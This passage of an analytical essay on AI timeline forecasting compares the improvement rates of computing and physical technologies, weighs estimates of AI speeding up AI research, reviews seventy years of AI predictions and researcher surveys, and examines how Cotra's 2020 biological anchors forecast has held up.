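Because the formula depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of years, it may also explain why fast product cycles help. A programmer can test a change in minutes, while someone with a new nuclear plant design may wait ten years for permits and construction before finding out whether it works.

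Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, explains why chip designers can keep their components independent and mechanical engineers usually can't. A chip processes signals with so little power that its elements hardly affect one another, so designers can test an element once and reuse it millions of times. A jet engine has to carry a lot of power, so its parts behave differently once connected, and side effects such as heat and vibration can destroy it. By Whitney's figures, about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts and bring it to full production in three years. An airliner with as many parts took about 5,000 people five years, or nearly 28 times as much labour.

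Some direct evidence suggests that entangled designs improve more slowly. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) studied 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. It counted six words, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in the 100 most-cited patents for each technology. These words tend to appear where one part of a design interferes with another. Technologies with fewer of them generally improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56, which would account for about a third of the variation in rates. The word count is a crude measure. MRI scanners had one of the lowest counts, yet Basnet and Magee list them beside jet engines as examples of complex products.

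In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the comparison to 1,757 technologies, which together cover nearly all US patents. They estimated each technology's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the patent citation network, because few of the technologies have measured performance records.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
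|---|---|
| Managing computer networks | 229% |
| Semiconductor devices | 43% |
| Average of all 1,757 | 19% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13% |
| Electric motors and engines | 9% |
| Drugs | 7% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |

Of the 1,757 technologies studied, the twenty that improve fastest all involve software, while more than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year. The number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates, so heavy spending doesn't seem to be enough to turn a slow technology into a fast one.

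The software figures deserve some caution. Singh and colleagues fitted their method to 30 technologies with measured rates, and no technology in Basnet and Magee's similar set improved faster than 65% a year. An estimate of 229% is well above that. But the ordering agrees with Albright's grades, even though the two studies used completely different evidence.

### The case for each class

AI is software that runs on chips, so computing is the obvious comparison, and recent growth rates support it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the main inputs to AI progress. One is that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same level of ability. Another is that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Both rates are faster than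 the classic version of Moore's law.

But most of that growth in capacity comes from buying more chips, and every chip needs a factory to make it, a building to house it and electricity to run it. Even the chip industry depends on slow physical work. Whitney writes that when he asked people in the industry what was difficult about designing chips, they usually told him how hard chips were to make. He also warns that packing hot components close together brings back some of the problems of mechanical design.

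Local opposition can slow construction too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects over three years came to $85 billion. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that shortages of power or capital may limit growth in computing. Capacity was still doubling about every seven months despite these constraints, so for now they are mainly evidence of what could slow AI down later.

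AI research also depends on hardware. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. Researchers still have to wait for chips to test an idea, though the wait is much shorter than the time needed to build a power plant.

The record for physical technology matters more if AI has to act outside a computer. One of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI covers the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Many of those tasks involve lifting, building or caring for people, so AI would need robots, with motors and batteries, to do them. An AI system that designs drugs would still need laboratory experiments and clinical trials. Someone who uses a definition based on research done at a desk can rely more on the computing record.

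### A worked example

Splitting AI progress into parts shows where the choice of class matters. Suppose that AI could do nearly all desk work if its "effective computing" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) grew a thousandfold, and that physical work would require robots to become four times as good for their price. Both targets are invented, but the growth rates come from Cunningham and colleagues and from Singh and colleagues.

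| Part | Computing view | Physical view |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× a year | 1.5× a year |
| Computing power | 3.3× a year | 1.4× a year |
| **Time for desk work** | **3 years** | **9 years** |
| Robots | improve like chips | improve like motors |
| **Time for robots** | **4 years** | **16 years** |

On the computing view, recent growth continues. Annual gains of 3 times and 3.3 times multiply to almost tenfold a year, or about a thousandfold in three years. Robots also improve about as fast as chips, because software is what limits them.

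On the physical view, companies run out of electricity and building sites, so computing power grows only because newer chips are better. Algorithmic progress also slows, to a rate some researchers have estimated for small models. Robots improve only as fast as their motors, which makes them by far the slowest part to improve.

Algorithms and computing power multiply, so faster progress in one can partly make up for slower progress in the other. If computing power slowed to 1.4× a year but algorithms kept improving at 3×, automating desk work would take about five years instead of nine. Robots and desk-bound AI can't substitute for each other, so a job that needs both can't be automated until the slower one is ready.

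A forecaster can treat AI software as computing and robots as physical technology, which gives three years for desk work and 16 for physical work. That seems more sensible than using either column alone, although AI might also help engineers design better motors.

The desk-work estimate depends heavily on whether algorithms can keep improving without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that better algorithms have so far helped big models much more than small ones. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would eventually not help until companies had bigger computers to run them on. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit big models because they were building big models. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

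### AI that speeds up AI research

Some people think AI belongs in neither class, because no earlier technology could take over the research that improves it. Albright's explanation for computing's success does include a feedback loop, though, since cheaper computers made innovation cheaper. But in the past this loop was too weak to sustain progress by itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries as different as farming and semiconductors that found steady progress required ever more research.

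They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This would require AI to improve algorithms that in turn improve AI, with each round of improvement at least as strong as the one before.

The estimate measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for AI models from the research group Epoch AI. Making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points. Historically, algorithms became three times as efficient in a year when research effort also roughly tripled. So for the loop to sustain itself, seven extra points of ability have to triple effective research, which works out at roughly 15% more for each point.

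They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become about ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

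In Lifland and colleagues' calculation, AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast while people keep adding chips and researchers. AI that can do this may still be too weak to keep progress accelerating if people stop adding more.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its result is sensitive to the inputs. They use an older estimate of progress in algorithms, but they also list one from 2026 that puts it at tenfold a year. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

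The 9% is also an average over the period since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

The fourfold gain is only what employees of an AI company estimated for their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that it is very likely too high. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. An earlier METR study found that AI made programmers less productive.

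Anthropic has also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code isn't the same as more research. More relevantly, one of its models made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. This too is a company's measurement of its own product, and Naam's data on real work at OpenAI and Google suggest the opposite. The trend in these measurements is probably more informative than their level, because a constant exaggeration would not produce a rise.

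Even a strong loop could stall if AI can't improve every part of it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still use half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this sort of limit to cause growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then slows when it reaches a part that AI can't improve. The slowest component in McNerney and colleagues' model has much the same effect.

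In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the strength of the loop depends partly on the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity, and on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. A company has to train, test and release a new model before its researchers can benefit from it, so a loop that is strong in theory could still take years to have a large effect.

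Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate at first in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. These are the parts of AI that already resemble computing. The loop could therefore widen the gap between the two columns of the worked example without bringing useful robots much closer. This possibility is a good reason to allow for much faster software progress than the computing record suggests, but the measurements so far don't show that such an acceleration has to happen.

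### Choosing a class to suit the conclusion

Someone who expects transformative AI soon can cite Moore's law, and someone who expects it late can cite nuclear power, both with real data. If people choose the reference class after deciding on the answer, the record makes their forecast look rigorous without adding any evidence for it.

One remedy is to choose the comparison by features we already had reason to think mattered, such as how much a design's parts depend on each other and how long each attempt takes. This leaves less room for choice than asking what AI feels similar to, but somebody still has to decide which parts of AI to look at, and the answer would be different for a chip, a data centre and a robot.

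A forecaster can also give weight to several reference classes. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within ten years is 70% based on the computing record and 10% based on the record of physical technology. A forecaster who trusts the two equally would estimate 40%. Giving computing 80% of the weight raises the estimate to 58%, and giving it 20% lowers the estimate to 22%. The weights are still a matter of judgment, but other people can see and debate them.

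Forecasters should average the probabilities from the two classes, not the dates. If one class implies four years and the other sixteen, the average date is ten years away, which might be unlikely under both.

Forecasters can also test the classes against nearer-term events. Suppose the computing view gives an 80% chance that AI computing capacity will at least triple next year, and the physical view gives 20%. If capacity does triple, a forecaster who had weighted the two views equally should give the computing view 80% of the weight, which raises their ten-year forecast from 40% to 58%. Recent growth in capacity favours the computing view. However, the two views may predict the same growth until power or money runs out, in which case a few more years of rapid growth would be weak evidence about the next ten.

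Even computing may be too broad a reference class for AI. RAND's 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines" was also about computers, and on most readings it did not come true. Success in predicting cheap communication and office computers is weak evidence that people can predict when a machine will be able to think, so earlier forecasts about AI itself may be a better guide.

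## Seventy years of predictions about AI

The founders of AI research made some of the boldest forecasts about it, and most of the dates they gave have passed. People who doubt short AI timelines often cite two of these founders, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see whether the founders were as overconfident as their reputation suggests. He also covers I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker who expected machines to design better machines.

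| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 | Too soon |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years | 1980 | Too soon |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | 2016, when he died | Too hedged to score |
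| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, few parts of intellect will be beyond machines | About 1997 | Too soon |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far cleverer than any human around 1994, give or take 10 years | 1984–2004 | Too soon |

Every prediction here that is specific enough to score gave too early a date. Good's forecasts also moved further into the future. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over scientific progress in 1978, 16 years ahead, and by 1970 his date for the cleverer machine was 24 years ahead.

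Muehlhauser still thinks people exaggerate the early hype. Right after his 1960 forecast, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. So it isn't clear that he was forecasting a machine as capable as a person in every way, and his remark about rough surroundings has held up well.

The most extreme quotation may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways. It suggested that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon by itself for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

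Most early researchers published no dates. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Unless one thinks the systems of 2022 qualified, the last group was right and the median answer was too early, though by much less than the famous quotations.

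The optimism came partly from a belief that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program good enough to win would be close to thinking in general. Deep Blue won by searching through moves very fast, and it could only play chess.

Some people doubted the optimists at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns might need a very different kind of computer, with each function spread over many components. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique that Muehlhauser finds impressive in hindsight. Muehlhauser guesses that 40 hours of study in the 1960s would have persuaded him to agree with the doubters, while fewer than 15, spent mostly with Simon and Minsky, might have left him believing the hype. He admits he can't really know this, because he knows how things turned out.

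### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that current predictions looked just like the failed ones.

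The comparison with non-experts is based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error.

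Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping people by what they worked on. The last column below comes from *Group Differences in AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, the research group Grace works with. It gives the dates by which people seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
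| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | About 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The large differences between the groups don't show which group knows more, partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career. The groups are also tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the data, as described in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65 instead of 95. How far ahead people placed AI had little to do with when they made the prediction (a correlation of 0.13). But most of the predictions were made within the same twenty years, so they provide little evidence about whether people have predicted AI to be 20 years away throughout the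 field's history. All six predictions from before 1980 placed AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years ahead, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

The match with the failed predictions is also less damning than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. The failed group was therefore bound to contain mostly short-range predictions.

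Forecasters who keep predicting that human-level AI is 20 years away aren't necessarily biased. If it had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date would always be 20 years away, and there would be an 18% chance that it still hadn't arrived after 50 years.

A bigger worry is that the people who make public predictions may be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

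### Moravec and the computing power of the brain

Very few people published dates for human-level AI in the 1970s and 1980s. Muehlhauser's collection has only three predictions made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolate computing power. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought AI mainly required faster computers.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that he thought people understood best:

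- The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

He then asked when a computer this fast would cost $1,000, since he expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only at around that price. The computing power $1,000 could buy had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s.

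By a rough calculation, the predicted date depends heavily on how fast computing power per dollar doubles. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions a new $1,600 Apple laptop that could execute more than 500 million instructions a second, or about 300 million per $1,000. Reaching 100 trillion per $1,000 takes a little over 18 doublings. Starting in 1999, that would happen in about 2017 at one doubling a year, 2027 at one every 18 months and 2036 at one every two years.

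The hardware forecast did well. By the early 2020s, graphics cards costing around $1,000 could do about 100 trillion operations a second, if one counts the simple, low-precision arithmetic that AI programs mostly use. On a stricter count of general-purpose instructions, $1,000 computers still fall short of the target.

The fastest supercomputers passed 100 trillion operations a second in the mid-2000s, but no computer could hold a sensible conversation then. In the 2020s, a $1,000 card could run a language model that wrote and conversed fluently, but no robot could do the range of physical work that a person does. These results fit poorly with an estimate that was based on vision and meant for robots. However, *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robot brains will start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

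Moravec correctly expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers got faster. He also suggested that programs would be trained at the factory on much larger computers and then copied into ordinary machines, which is roughly how companies build AI now. But he thought nobody would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar computer to making one artificial human. AI companies now spend billions on computers, so a forecast tied to the price of a home computer leaves out much of what drives progress.

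His estimate of the brain's computing power also kept rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting it at one trillion operations a second in the early 1970s, ten trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a machine that powerful in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on a huge project and expected a $10,000 machine between 2020 and 2030. He later raised the computing target tenfold and cut the price to $1,000, but his date hardly moved, partly by luck, because the price of computing had been falling faster than before. A 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy also compared computers with the brain, and deciding how much computing is enough was again difficult.

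### The milestones in the 2016 survey

Surveys can include people who would not volunteer a prediction, though people can still choose whether to answer. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do specific tasks. Levermore (2023) checked which of those tasks AI could already do, and found that it had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

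The median date for AI to write a high-school essay, for example, was 2026, but chatbots were writing them by early 2023.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. He shuffled their dates at random among the milestones, and the shuffled forecasts did worse than the real ones, with a Brier score of 0.31. Forecasting 50% for every milestone would have scored 0.25. The result is weak evidence of skill because he shuffled the dates only once, and he treats it as a reason to change one's mind only slightly.

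Forecasts for some later milestones also look too late. According to VentureBeat, researchers in the 2023 survey estimated that AI would need 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. By 2026 AI systems were already writing original proofs, so that date is probably much too late.

### How the survey dates have moved

Survey respondents also estimate the year by which there is an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median from all four editions. It was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Over eight years, the median wait fell from 45 years to 18.

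Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, so it was already out of date when it appeared. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The biggest change in the forecasts came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT appeared during that time, but the survey also expanded from two publication venues to six, so part of the change could reflect who answered.

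The wording of the question affects the forecast even more than the year of the survey. When the latest survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later than the median for tasks. The gap is hard to explain, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a similar gap, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Quoting only one of these dates leaves out a very different forecast from the same survey.

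The dates haven't moved steadily earlier over the longer run, either. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report an earlier survey in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The latest survey is back in that range. The definitions and respondents differ, but the similar dates are a reason not to extrapolate a trend from four editions.

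If researchers used all the evidence available to them, nobody would be able to predict which way they would next revise their forecasts. All three revisions since 2016 have been towards earlier dates. This might mean that researchers adjust too slowly, but three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

The latest survey also gives a median 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The accuracy of forecasts about essays and theorems is very weak evidence of whether that figure is reasonable.

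### Which way to correct

Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he expected. Stretching every AI forecast by the same factor would have moved the essay milestone from 2026 to 2056. But moving every date earlier because of the essay result would work badly for the forecasts that make headlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades the loudest public predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026. Four were too early, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The fifth, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. Five predictions chosen for being loud are a poor sample, but they show that some AI forecasts are still too early.

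The two kinds of error are compatible, because the founders were mostly predicting general intelligence, while the survey milestones that arrived early were specific tasks, mostly in writing and coding. Superforecasters have also expected some milestones of this kind later than they came. AI can master a task early because the task needs less general ability than people thought, as when Deep Blue won at chess, and such a success is little evidence of when transformative AI will come. That explanation becomes less convincing as a single system passes many unrelated milestones, which Deep Blue did not do.

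The surveys' dates for general AI haven't arrived yet, so nobody knows whether they are too early or too late. The exception is the 1972 survey, whose dates have mostly passed. Most of its respondents were too optimistic, but they had seen none of the methods that researchers use now.

This gives a forecaster more reason to widen the range in both directions than to shift the median. But a range can be too wide to be useful. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said that AI would take five to 500 years. He will probably be right, but his forecast would not have helped anyone make plans.

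## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and how it aged

Moravec asked when a $1,000 computer would match the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also started from the brain, but asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), contains the model that Luu criticised, and it shaped much of the debate about AI timelines in the early 2020s. The report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

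All of those dates are still in the future. But the model extrapolates several trends, and there are now several years of data to check them against.

### From a brain to a date

For each year, the model compares the computation needed to train a transformative system with the amount the biggest spender could buy. It measures both in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that this approach is appealing because, if computation is a key bottleneck, forecasters can track something measurable instead of guessing directly when AI will be good enough.

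The path that Cotra considered likeliest goes like this:

- The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Cotra multiplies this by ten, partly because the machines people design tend to be less efficient than what evolution has produced.
- A neural network that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Judging by how much data earlier networks needed, it would have to learn from about 10¹³ examples.
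- Each example lasts as long as the system has to run before it gets useful feedback, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. It could be a second for predicting the next word, or months for learning a profession. This path assumes about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds.

Multiplying the three gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹³, or about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's median is ten times higher. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who went through the calculation in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, suspects this is because she combined whole probability distributions, while he multiplied only their middle values.

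Cotra was very unsure about the horizon length and about whether brain size was the right comparison, so she used six "anchors" and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns roughly as a child does, but less efficiently | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
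| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | Even more than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

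Cotra also gave almost no probability to transformative AI requiring as little compute as the largest training run of 2019, and she reduced the probability of requirements up to 10,000 times larger, because some company would probably have built a transformative system already if so little compute were enough. One commenter thought this was one-sided, since AI had also improved more than one would expect if it still needed fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute. Cotra replied that she had already accounted for that by giving lower weights to the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

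The rest of the model consists of three trends. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. The most anyone will spend on a single training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that it halves every two years and falls by at most a factor of a thousand in total.

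The next table follows that anchor. It starts from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and treats each limit as a sudden stop, although Cotra's curves flatten gradually.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
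| 2044 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | $430 billion | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

On these numbers, somebody could afford the training run in 2044. But the model treats the requirement as a distribution, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The model's probability for each year is the share of that distribution below the amount of compute somebody could afford that year, and it reaches 50% in 2052. Cotra thought other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data, might cause delays, while cheaper routes might bring transformative AI sooner. She guessed these would roughly cancel out and rounded her median to 2050.

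### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". Alexander paraphrased him as saying that people keep making these estimates, and that someone will publish another one putting AI 30 years away when it is only two years away.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the forecast is that brains and computers work so differently that the computation one uses doesn't tell us how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find a new method long before they could afford to make the old ones work through scale alone. Alexander compares this to flight, which was impossible in 1900 and possible by 1920. Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own, but he offered Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

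The best evidence that the brain is a useful comparison comes from Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers. He compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions were typically 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient. If the gap is similar across many kinds of machine, it might be similar for AI too. A defender of the method, commenting on Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, admits that the evidence for a constant gap is small and fragile. He would trust it more if someone repeated the comparison with the machines of 1950 or 2000 and got the same result. He still considers biological anchors, despite their flaws, better than any other way to forecast AI.

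The model's forecast also depends heavily on the inputs its users choose. Shah put in his own numbers and got a median of about 2055. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, later recalled adjusting Cotra's parameters and getting about 2030. A sceptic asked him why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions. That may well be true, but such different results mean the anchors did little to determine the answer, which is much of what Yudkowsky was claiming.

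Karnofsky argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions the report doesn't make about how AI will develop. He also accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method. He values it for putting bounds on the date of transformative AI, as he explains in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Cotra's weights show how such a bound could work, since she put an 80% chance on the long-horizon amount of computation, or less, being enough for transformative AI even with 2020 algorithms. Anyone who thinks companies will be able to afford that much this century, but expects no transformative AI, should be able to explain what else will be missing.

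This is a decent argument against people who think AI is centuries away. It is much weaker as a limit on how soon AI could arrive, because a generous estimate of the computation needed doesn't rule out a method that needs less. The argument that companies would already have built a system that needed little computation does count against very early dates. But Cotra applied it only up to 10,000 times the computation of the largest training run of 2019. By her own trends, companies could afford that much by about 2026, so the argument gives little reason to rule out later years. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against the 10% chance by 2031.

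### What the later data showed

Cotra soon shortened her own timeline. In 2020 she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. By August 2022 she had raised it to 35%, and she put the chance by 2050 at 60% (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives her new median as 2040. Her main reasons for the change were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast AI progress.

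In February 2026 Alexander checked the original forecast again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mostly using a 2025 report card by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. He found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing had been close.

The spending forecast was an achievement, because even Shah, who admired the report, had thought $1 billion for a single training run by 2025 remarkably high. The price forecast is less surprising, since simple trends have predicted the cost of computing well in back-tests. Luu doubted that Cotra had much basis for her price forecast, but he was mainly concerned with the years after 2025, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

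Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had expected. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate is about 200%, or threefold. Companies also began to train their models for longer, which she had left out. Together, Alexander writes, these errors led her to forecast that effective computing would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

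Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this to mean that the basic approach was sound but one bad estimate ruined the forecast. The commenter who defended the method under Yudkowsky's post instead says the error arose because Cotra's model left out the acceleration AI would cause before it became transformative. But Alexander thinks this effect had barely begun by early 2026, so it can't explain much of the error in the growth rates up to then.

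### The estimate of algorithmic progress

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed about 1/44 of the computation AlexNet had used, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

That rate is about 68% a year, more than twice what Cotra used. She lowered it because large groups of researchers had been competing directly on this narrow problem, whereas nobody could work directly on the efficiency of a transformative system that didn't exist yet. She warned that this adjustment left "massive room for judgment" and that some readers might adjust in the other direction. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the gap between her rate and 200%, and the study accounts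 for the rest.

Alexander attributes the rest to the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 system is easy, and researchers had already found most of the obvious savings, while more room for improvement remained at the frontier. He reports that later research found the apparent rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

The study was also a weak basis for a forecast of several decades. It had six data points covering seven years, and in the back-tests of technology costs, error in the estimated rate became the main source of forecast error once the forecast period was longer than the period covered by the data. Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

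The limit on algorithmic progress matters as much as the rate, so correcting the rate alone wouldn't have fixed the forecast for this path. In the worked example, threefold progress each year would reach the thousandfold limit by 2026. The required computation would then stop falling, and the training run would still not become affordable until 2044. Without the limit, it would become affordable in about 2033.

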